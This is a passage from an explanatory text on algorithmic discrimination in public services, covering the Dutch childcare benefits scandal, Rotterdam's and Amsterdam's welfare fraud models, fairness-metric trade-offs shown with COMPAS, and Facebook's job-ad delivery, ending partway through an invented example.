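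William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but said they lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would judge whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill to Parliament. A week later, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. In *New inquiry* (2026), the committee noted concerns about bias in facial recognition.

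The law or the code will need to settle the threshold. The Cognitec program produced no false matches for any group at 0.9 and many for Black women at 0.8. Passing a test offers little protection if a force may change the threshold afterwards.

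## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Like British police forces, the Dutch tax authority had a person check its software's results. A member of staff reviewed each childcare benefit application that the risk model flagged, but the authority never told them why the model had flagged it. Not being a Dutch citizen could raise an applicant's risk score. In the same years, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Many people now cite the scandal as the standard example of an algorithm that ruined families, though the model was a fairly small part of what went wrong.

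Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen: De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) builds on it and reaches harsher conclusions.

### How the model chose applications

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, which covers 33.3% of the cost for high earners and up to 96% for poor families. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the entitlement later, which makes the benefit easy to abuse. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The case added to political pressure to fight fraud, which had been growing since 2011.

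In 2013 the tax authority began using what it called a risk classification model. Staff trained it on past applications marked correct or incorrect, using several dozen features, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Training produced a scorecard that assigned points to each feature. Every month the model scored all applications between 0 and 1, giving higher scores to those that more closely resembled past incorrect ones. An employee told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that reviewers received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The tax authority had said elsewhere that reviewers checked practically everything above 0.8 and some cases below it.

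The nationality feature recorded only whether the applicant was Dutch, and Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch. On the scorecard of May 2018, the two answers were worth 8 points and −1 point. The head of the benefits office said that being foreign raised the score but was never enough by itself to make it high. Documents show the feature in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had been included since 2013. It was dropped when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. In July 2017, the tax authority had assured the regulator that nationality was not a selection criterion. The head of the benefits office corrected that statement almost two years later.

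Staff added new examples and retrained the model from time to time, which produced a list of features and the points assigned to each. The authority could have shown reviewers this list. Amnesty International calls the model a black box that could change how it worked without its programmers' intervention, which makes it sound more mysterious than it was.

### From a high score to a ruined family

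A high score could delay a parent's payments and usually led to a request for documents. A person then reviewed the application, so the stricter European rules on fully automated decisions did not apply, even though the reviewer knew only that the computer had flagged the application as suspicious. Parents who asked which document was missing or what they had got wrong often received no answer.

The tax authority treated small mistakes as grounds for reclaiming the entire benefit. Suppose childcare costs €20,000 a year and a poor family receives 96% of that, or €19,200. The parents should pay the other €800 but manage only €500. If the authority had recalculated the benefit on the €19,700 actually paid, it would have reclaimed €288. Instead, it could demand the full €19,200. A rich family that made the same mistake would owe €6,660, because its benefit covered only 33.3% of the cost.

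Officials marked some parents as fraudsters. If these parents had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking whether they had meant to cheat. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the results were debt, unemployment, eviction, mental illness and divorce.

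Child protection services took some of the children away from their parents. The government letter *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)*, dated September 2026 and republished on the Dutch parliamentary papers website 1848.nl, sets out help for these young people and acknowledges that state interventions had accumulated, beginning with the wrongful recoveries. It is hard to know how many of the children would have gone into care anyway.

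### How much of this the model caused

The model performed only the first step, selecting files for review. The all-or-nothing approach came from the tax authority's strict reading of the benefits law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Officials decided whom to call a fraudster and refused to explain their decisions. They also had to show that fighting fraud recovered at least as much money as it cost, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible. A parent whose file had been selected at random would have faced the same treatment.

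The model probably did not select most of the victims. If it sent reviewers 100 applications a month from the start of 2013 until October 2018, it selected about 7,000 in total. By June 2021, some 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The rule about scores above 0.8 could have added to the model's selections, but the gap is large.

In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to catch organised fraud, and many parents came under suspicion through its work. The team often investigated a whole childcare agency together with the parents who used it. Its staff also searched the benefit records by nationality, using queries written by hand. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian citizens, officials retrieved data on all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, but their own analysis found no link between nationality and abuse.

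The authority also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), until 2020. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that it contained notes about people's "non-western appearance" and donations to mosques. The paper describes the childcare scandal under the heading of this blacklist, but the FSV recorded suspicions about people and was separate from the model that scored applications. The government later conceded, in a letter on 1848.nl, that the events around the FSV and the model had shown that parts of the tax authority's risk selection broke the rules.

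The nationality feature explains little about who was harmed. Many Caribbean families were among the victims, even though people from Curaçao and the other Dutch islands are Dutch citizens and the model treated them like other Dutch citizens on this feature. Officials referred to some of these families as an "Antillean nest".

### Why the state's defence of the nationality feature failed

A scorecard that gives people a higher risk score for not being Dutch has the structure of direct discrimination, because it treats them worse on the basis of nationality itself, not a proxy for it. The EU's Racial Equality Directive expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore relied on Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Protocol 12 to the European Convention on Human Rights and the Dutch constitution, all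 of which allow such a difference if the state can justify it.

The most obvious justification for using nationality was that foreigners can claim the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the feature did not record whether they did. It put a German registered in Rotterdam and a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit in the same category as somebody with no right to be in the country. The regulator pointed out that a feature combining nationality with registration or a residence permit would have been more accurate and less intrusive. The tax authority had to prove that the distinction was proportionate, and it did not.

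The tax authority said that it had improved the form and its information for the public, that people then made fewer mistakes, and that nationality stopped being useful for prediction. This suggests that improving the form and the information was a better solution than using nationality to predict mistakes, even if foreigners did make more of them, perhaps because they struggled with Dutch forms.

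The regulator concluded that the model discriminated by nationality but did not find race discrimination sufficiently proven. It could not establish that the tax authority had aimed to distinguish people by ethnic origin or could have foreseen that effect. Amnesty International called it racial profiling, which means singling people out for investigation because of their origin without an objective justification, whether intentionally or not. The government replied that the model contained no data on race or ethnicity, that recording whether somebody was Dutch did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, and that nobody had shown that officials stopped benefits on that basis. The second claim is wrong, and the third is irrelevant because the unequal treatment lay in who was checked. The first is stronger, since the model counted a Dutch citizen of Moroccan descent as Dutch. Answering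 it fully would require knowing how the checks were distributed across ethnic groups.

Amnesty International also infers from the nationality feature that the designers thought foreigners more prone to fraud. They may have, but a developer who used every available fact would also have included nationality and let training determine how many points it was worth. The searches for Ghanaians and the "Antillean nest" remark are much better evidence of prejudice, and they concern officials in the fraud teams. Van Schie and colleagues attribute discriminatory Dutch systems to beliefs about who deserves help that are widely shared within public institutions, rather than to individual programmers or officials.

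### Apologies and compensation

In late 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, the tax news service Nextens reported. The state secretary responsible accepted the regulator's findings in a letter to the lower house of parliament and apologised again to parents.

The government had promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. According to official figures cited by Amnesty International, 19,000 of the 42,000 parents who had come forward by June 2021 had received that or more. Amnesty objected that the scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination. It also wanted binding human rights impact assessments and a ban on using nationality in risk scores.

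Five years later the process is still going on. The government has finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, according to its progress report for the first half of 2026, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). The remaining work is mostly compensation for further damage, such as illness. Parents can claim this through a government website, where they may get an offer within a month, or by telling their story to a foundation called SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), SGH settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675 for every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027. In October the government expected to miss that date, and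 Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million.

The cost to the state may grow because, in a new ruling, the district court in The Hague held it liable for the harm suffered by the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling in December 2026 (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

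### How checking a group makes it look guilty

An office that checks one group more often will record more errors in that group, and a model trained on those records may direct checks to the same group again. Suppose 8,000 citizens and 2,000 non-citizens apply for a benefit every year, and one application in ten contains an error in both groups. Staff have time for 800 checks. In the first year, officials distrust foreigners and check 400 applications from each group. In the second year, a model directs all 800 checks to non-citizens because they have more recorded errors per application.

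| | Citizens | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Actual errors each year | 800 | 200 |
| First year: checks | 400 | 400 |
| First year: errors found | 40 | 40 |
| Recorded errors per application after one year | 0.5% | 2% |
| Second year: checks | 0 | 800 |
| Second year: errors found | 0 | 80 |
| Recorded errors per application after two years | 0.25% | 3% |

Non-citizens appear four times as likely as citizens to make errors after one year and twelve times as likely after two, although both groups make errors at the same rate. In the second year, none of the 800 errors by citizens are noticed.

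This loop works only if the developers count unchecked applications as correct. If they train the model on checked applications alone, the first year gives 40 errors out of 400 for each group, so the model learns no difference between them. The labels can still be biased if reviewers are stricter with one group, as at the invented bank. The Dutch nationality feature had lost its predictive value by 2018, so if it was ever part of such a loop, the effect did not keep growing as it does in the table. An office can protect itself by checking some applications at random every year and comparing the error rates.

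### SyRI and the right to private life

Before the government fell, a court had stopped another Dutch fraud detection system. Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, combined personal data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing tax or benefit fraud. The authorities used it only in what they called problem neighbourhoods, where many residents were poor or had a migration background. In 2019 the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty warned of its risks to human rights.

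On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention, the right to respect for private life. The court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between people's privacy and the legitimate aim of fighting fraud. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people whose data the model used could check how it worked. The judges saw a danger of discrimination but did not have to decide whether any had occurred.

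That made the case much easier to win than a discrimination claim, because under Article 8 the secrecy counted against the state. The parents in the childcare scandal were in a weaker position because for years hardly anyone outside the tax authority knew about its model. In *Rechtsbescherming tegen algoritmische discriminatie in Europa*, a 2025 report for the Council of Europe, Xenidis uses their case as an example of how hard it is for wrongly accused people to find out why a system suspected them, let alone challenge it.

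### Language as a stand-in for origin in Rotterdam

Outsiders know far more about the model that Rotterdam used between 2017 and 2021 to pick welfare recipients for investigation. After a long series of requests, the city gave the code and the trained model to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. The city refused to hand over the training data, but accidentally left them in the source code of some charts it sent.

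The consultancy Accenture had helped to build the model, which used 315 facts about each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients. In a typical year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients. Some had home visits in which inspectors reportedly counted toothbrushes. The label "fraud" in the training data included honest mistakes.

Ethnicity was not among the 315 facts, but about 20 of them concerned language. The journalists made two copies of the data, one in which everybody spoke poor Dutch and one in which everybody spoke it well, and left the other facts unchanged. Collier had used the same test at St George's. The model flagged people 2.22 times as often in the copy with poor Dutch. Anyone can explore the model in a similar way on the interactive website *Rotterdam Risk Scores*.

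Poor Dutch is an imperfect proxy for origin. Rotterdam pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands read badly, and the model flagged Turkish speakers less often than average. But nationally, people with a non-Western migration background make up 51% of those on municipal welfare, so a penalty for poor Dutch affects them disproportionately. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high-risk based on language, and Rotterdam concluded that the language features were unacceptable.

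Deleting the 20 features might not have been enough, because other entries recorded appointments about the city's language requirement. Caseworkers also estimated how long each person would need to find a job, and tended to give longer estimates to people who had not met the requirement. Disadvantages could also add up. When Lighthouse Reports gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged them more than five times as often as when everyone had the profile of a single Dutch man.

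The training data represented the city's recipients poorly. They came from random checks, anonymous tips and themed investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Around half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative set would have included about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than any other feature, and young people scored highest.

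Rotterdam's evaluation found the model 50% better than picking people at random. If random checks find breaches in 21 cases out of 100, the model would find them in about 32, and the other 68 people would be investigated without a breach being found. Lighthouse Reports could not tell whether people investigated needlessly were more often migrants or women, because it did not have the labels showing who had broken the rules. Some of the differences in scores may also reflect real differences in how often people broke the rules.

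Van Schie and colleagues argue that Rotterdam could have spotted the problem before launch by asking what each feature implied about the city's idea of a good citizen. The city's code also included a simpler check for whether the model flagged too many people of a certain age, sex or district, but nobody ran it. Rotterdam changed the features four times and suspended the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published their findings. It concluded that such a model could never be entirely free of bias, although Amsterdam later tried to build a fair one.

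## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

In 2019, while Rotterdam was still using its welfare model, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, which was intended to be fairer. The city tested the model for bias, corrected what it found, consulted welfare recipients and published the design, but it stopped the project in November 2023 after a pilot of a few months.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of AI systems used by public bodies. Amsterdam, however, gave its model and the model's documents to Lighthouse Reports, which investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits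 of Ethical AI* explains. The journalists had to trust those totals. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### A model to take over the first look

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator. In those cases, he said, the city has "wrongly harassed people".

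Amsterdam intended Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out all protected grounds, including sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds the contributions up. This lets staff see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

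According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement employee checked whether the model's flag made sense, another investigated, and someone in a different department made the decision. Staff also had training and written instructions meant to stop them from trusting the model too much. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

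The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, which staff had labelled as "investigation worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that the model could inherit caseworkers' past bias from these labels. The data also overrepresented "investigation worthy" cases. They made up more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people.

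### Four ways to count wrongful flags

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) tells developers to consider which groups a model might harm and how, choose a measure of fairness that fits those harms, and compare the groups on that measure. The choice of measure matters because the same model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error rates for the first version of Smart Check. Converted into people, they look like this:

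| For every 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and warranted investigation | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged wrongly | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, but warranted investigation | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, and did not warrant it | 226 | 393 |

Four measures of fairness follow from these counts. (The percentages are the published ones, which differ slightly from the rounded counts.)

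| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged: all flags ÷ all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate (FDR): wrong flags ÷ all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share: wrong flags ÷ all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate (FPR): wrong flags ÷ applicants who did not warrant investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Three of the four measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. But the second measure could be used to argue that the model was unfair to Dutch people, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong.

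The city chose the third measure because it reasoned that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so every group should bear an equal share of them. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The choice is defensible, but the measure doesn't account for how many people in each group had done nothing wrong. If the model had wrongly flagged 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the city would have counted it as fair, even though it would have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order (150 of 403) and 28% of the Dutch ones (150 of 530).

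### Why the measures cannot all be equal

These measures are related algebraically. Let *p* be the share of a group who warrant investigation, and let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of those people the model flags. In the first table, *p* is about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, while TPR is about 59% for non-Dutch applicants and 44% for Dutch applicants.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* warrant investigation, and the model rightly flags *pN* × TPR of them. Each right flag comes with FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong ones. For example, if a third of all flags are wrong, there is half a wrong flag for every right one. The number of wrong flags is therefore *pN* × TPR × FDR/(1 − FDR). Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who did not warrant investigation gives the false positive rate:

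FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

For non-Dutch applicants this is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44, and for Dutch applicants it is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26. These results must match the published rates because all the numbers come from the same counts, but the formula shows what each factor contributes. If the city had given both groups the same FDR and the same TPR, the first factor would still have been 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch applicants, so the false positive rate would have been about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants.

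All three rates can be equal if *p* is the same in both groups, or if the model never flags anybody wrongly, because FDR and FPR are then zero for everyone. A useful model that makes some wrong flags cannot equalize all three when *p* differs. Even a perfect model would then flag different shares of the two groups, because it would flag exactly those who warranted it.

The first three measures in the table can all be equal across groups at once, because the third is the first multiplied by the second. Amsterdam's model could have come very close to this by flagging 346 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants at random. About 40% of those flags would have been wrong, almost exactly the same share as for Dutch applicants. The model would have looked fair on all three measures but been useless for assessing non-Dutch applicants.

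Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. That is too strong. The algebra rules out making everything equal at once, but it does not prevent all the gaps from narrowing together. Suppose better records of applicants' assets had removed 100 of the 177 wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants and 87 of the 137 among Dutch applicants, leaving the right flags alone. These are the gaps between the two groups before and after, in percentage points:

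| Measure | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 17.2 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.7 |

The conflict appears when developers have no better information and can only move errors from one group to another. For instance, removing wrong flags only among non-Dutch applicants brings their false positive rate closer to the Dutch one. But it also makes the flags on them even more reliable, which widens the gap in the false discovery rate, as happened when Amsterdam corrected its model.

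### The dispute over COMPAS

Researchers worked out this conflict during an argument about COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal courts. Made by the company Northpointe, it scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 defendants with their arrest records for the two years after they were scored.

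According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered that a high score meant much the same for both groups. ProPublica's figures supported this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated higher risk went on to reoffend.

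The two sides used different measures, and both calculated them correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the formula above, in slightly different notation, to show why the measures can conflict. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When the rates differ like this, a score whose warnings are equally reliable for both groups cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both. Even if the warnings had been equally reliable and had caught the same share of reoffenders in each group, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also caught a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

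Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping the warnings equally reliable would require COMPAS to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%. In some cases Chouldechova would prefer to let the reliability differ, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group. The law may or may not allow a correction by group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on any threshold. They considered three conditions for a fair score. First, scores should match actual rates within each group, so that 30% of the people who score 30% reoffend. Second, reoffenders in both groups should have the same average score. Third, so should people who do not reoffend. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly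 or the groups reoffend at equal rates, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgment, so replacing a program with caseworkers does not remove the problem.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the COMPAS data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The data also record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes at the time. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, comparing the groups' error rates can mislead.

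### When caseworkers supply the right answers

Amsterdam's figures have the same weakness. In the formula, *p* is supposed to be the share of people who warrant investigation, but the city knew only which people its staff had judged to warrant it. If the staff were stricter with one group, every measure in the table would be inaccurate, including those that looked favourable to that group.

If non-Dutch and Dutch applicants really warranted investigation equally often, in 470 cases out of 1,000, staff would have given the label wrongly to 127 of the 597 non-Dutch applicants who had it. Assuming the model flagged those 127 as often as the others with that label, it would have wrongly flagged about 75 of them, and the city would have counted those flags as correct. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would be about 48% instead of 33%. Non-Dutch applicants would then do worse on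 the one measure where Dutch applicants had seemed to do worse.

Nobody has shown that this happened, and staff may equally have erred in the other direction. A test that uses the staff's own labels cannot detect either error, as in the example of the invented bank.

### Correcting the first model

In May 2022, the city tried the first model on applications from the previous year. Staff rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The model did not use nationality or gender as features, so some proxies for them must have remained.

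The city also checked its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which organisations seldom do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, using the kind of weighting that the paper for the engineers in the mathematics task described. In an invented set of 100 non-Western and 100 Western applicants, suppose that 60 of the first group and 40 of the second have the label "investigation worthy". A computer that learns from these data gains by giving a higher score to anything that hints at a non-Western nationality. The developers can remove that incentive with these weights:

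| Applicants | Number | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

In the weighted data, half of each group is labelled worth investigating, so a hint about nationality no longer helps the model predict the label. The developers need to know people's nationality to set the weights, but the finished model does not use it and gives two identical applications the same score.

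In tests, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as the city wanted, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and people without children, which had already put parents at a disadvantage. The city had corrected only for nationality, and its own analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

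Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about this kind of gap in the tests. Equal treatment of migrants as a whole does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women. In an invented example, a model wrongly flags 5 of 100 migrant men, 25 of 100 migrant women, 25 of 100 other men and 5 of 100 other women. It would pass separate checks for migrant status and gender, because the rate is 15% for migrants, non-migrants, men and women alike, yet migrant women are five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as migrant men. A city can test for such combinations, but each added characteristic leaves fewer people in every group, which makes the results less reliable.

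### The pilot turns the bias round

Smart Check went live in the spring and summer of 2023 and scored nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding cases that deserved investigation.

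City sources describe the result more favourably. In *Slimme Check*, on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, Goelzer (2024) writes that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Goelzer gives no figures, while Lighthouse Reports published totals supplied by the city, so the less favourable description is better supported. The register entry now lists the model as out of use but still includes the city's claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

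The model flagged extra applicants because it had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, and it scored new applicants as if the same were true of them. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case in the training data was worth investigating, and only 7% of live applicants warranted investigation, the same score would mean a chance of about 9% for a live applicant. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

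The change in the mix does not explain why the bias reversed, and might even have been expected to push the other way. When most people in a group warrant investigation, the model has few people left to flag wrongly, which keeps the group's false positive share down. This helped non-Dutch applicants in the test figures, because more of them had the label. Nearly all live applicants had nothing to investigate, so that advantage would have shrunk and the non-Dutch false positive share would have risen relative to the Dutch share, but it fell instead.

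The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants. The developers had set the weights to cancel a pattern in old investigations. If nationality and the need for investigation were less closely connected among the people who applied in 2023, the weights would have overcorrected and shifted suspicion onto Dutch applicants. The pilot's bias also ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias. Staff decided which flags were wrong, so their habits may have affected the count of wrong flags.

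Chance could also have contributed to the gap. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, which is 22% more. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. If it wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, also 22% more, chance would be an unlikely explanation. We can't tell from the percentage alone which case is closer to the truth. A longer pilot could have provided enough data to tell, and some of the team wanted another 12 months.

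### Stopping, and what to do instead

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" state that the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

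The strongest opposition came from the people the model would score. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in late 2021. Its objections led the developers to drop some features, including year of birth. But in March 2022 the council advised the city to abandon the experiment because of its effect on citizens' fundamental rights. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate.

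This objection does not depend on any measure of fairness. A model with identical error rates for every group would still search the personal data of the other 97%, so the objection is closer to the privacy case against SyRI than to a discrimination claim. It is weaker when the model is compared with the existing process, as the city intended, because caseworkers already read every application and errors that are not fraud can also leave people in debt. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said that the existing system was discriminatory too, and that the council had always said so.

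De Zwart also told the city to stop. He argued that using the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown a need great enough to justify that risk. He objects to judging people's future behaviour from data about the past, and asked why the city did not build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but a person it wrongly flagged would probably get an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit. Amnesty International also opposes using AI for decisions of this kind in social services. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has reviewed systems for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without protected characteristics.

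In a blog post also called *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) instead proposes putting a value on each good and bad outcome, choosing the system with the best total, and compensating people whom it wrongly classified. In his view, the various fairness measures seem to rest on a false intuition that every disparity could be zero. Paying people for needless investigations is a good idea that nobody in Amsterdam appears to have tried. But somebody would still have to decide how many needless home visits are acceptable to prevent one debt, and a single total can hide both that decision and which group gets the visits.

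Some people who worked on Smart Check thought that stopping it left the problem of bias unaddressed. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

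## Facebook's job advertisements before the Dutch and French equality bodies

In 2025 the Dutch and French equality bodies, the public institutions that examine discrimination complaints, both decided that Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements discriminated indirectly by sex, although the employers had not asked for this. A woman to whom Facebook never shows a vacancy doesn't find out that the job existed, so she doesn't know to complain, whereas an Amsterdam welfare applicant would usually notice being investigated.

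In October 2016 ProPublica revealed that advertisers of jobs and housing on Facebook could exclude people by characteristics such as gender and race. Facebook took two and a half years to remove the feature, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025) reports that Facebook's owner, Meta, now restricts the targeting of job, housing and credit ads in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories. But these restrictions apply to advertisers' choices, and Facebook's algorithms also determine who sees each ad.

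### How Facebook chooses who sees an advertisement

An employer who advertises on Facebook sets an audience (such as all adults in the Netherlands), an objective (such as clicks on a link to the vacancy) and a budget. The budget pays to reach only a small part of the audience, so Facebook chooses who sees the ad. Its system estimates how likely each user is to click, based on how people reacted to earlier ads, and favours those with the highest estimates.

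Suppose that a garage in a small town advertises for a mechanic and can pay for 1,000 people to see the ad. On that day 5,000 men and 5,000 women in the town use Facebook. (All figures are invented, and the system's estimates are correct.)

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Users with a 4% chance of clicking | 1,000 | 200 |
| Chance of clicking for the rest | 1.5% | 0.875% |
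| Clicks if everybody saw the ad | 100 | 50 |
| People who see the ad | 833 | 167 |

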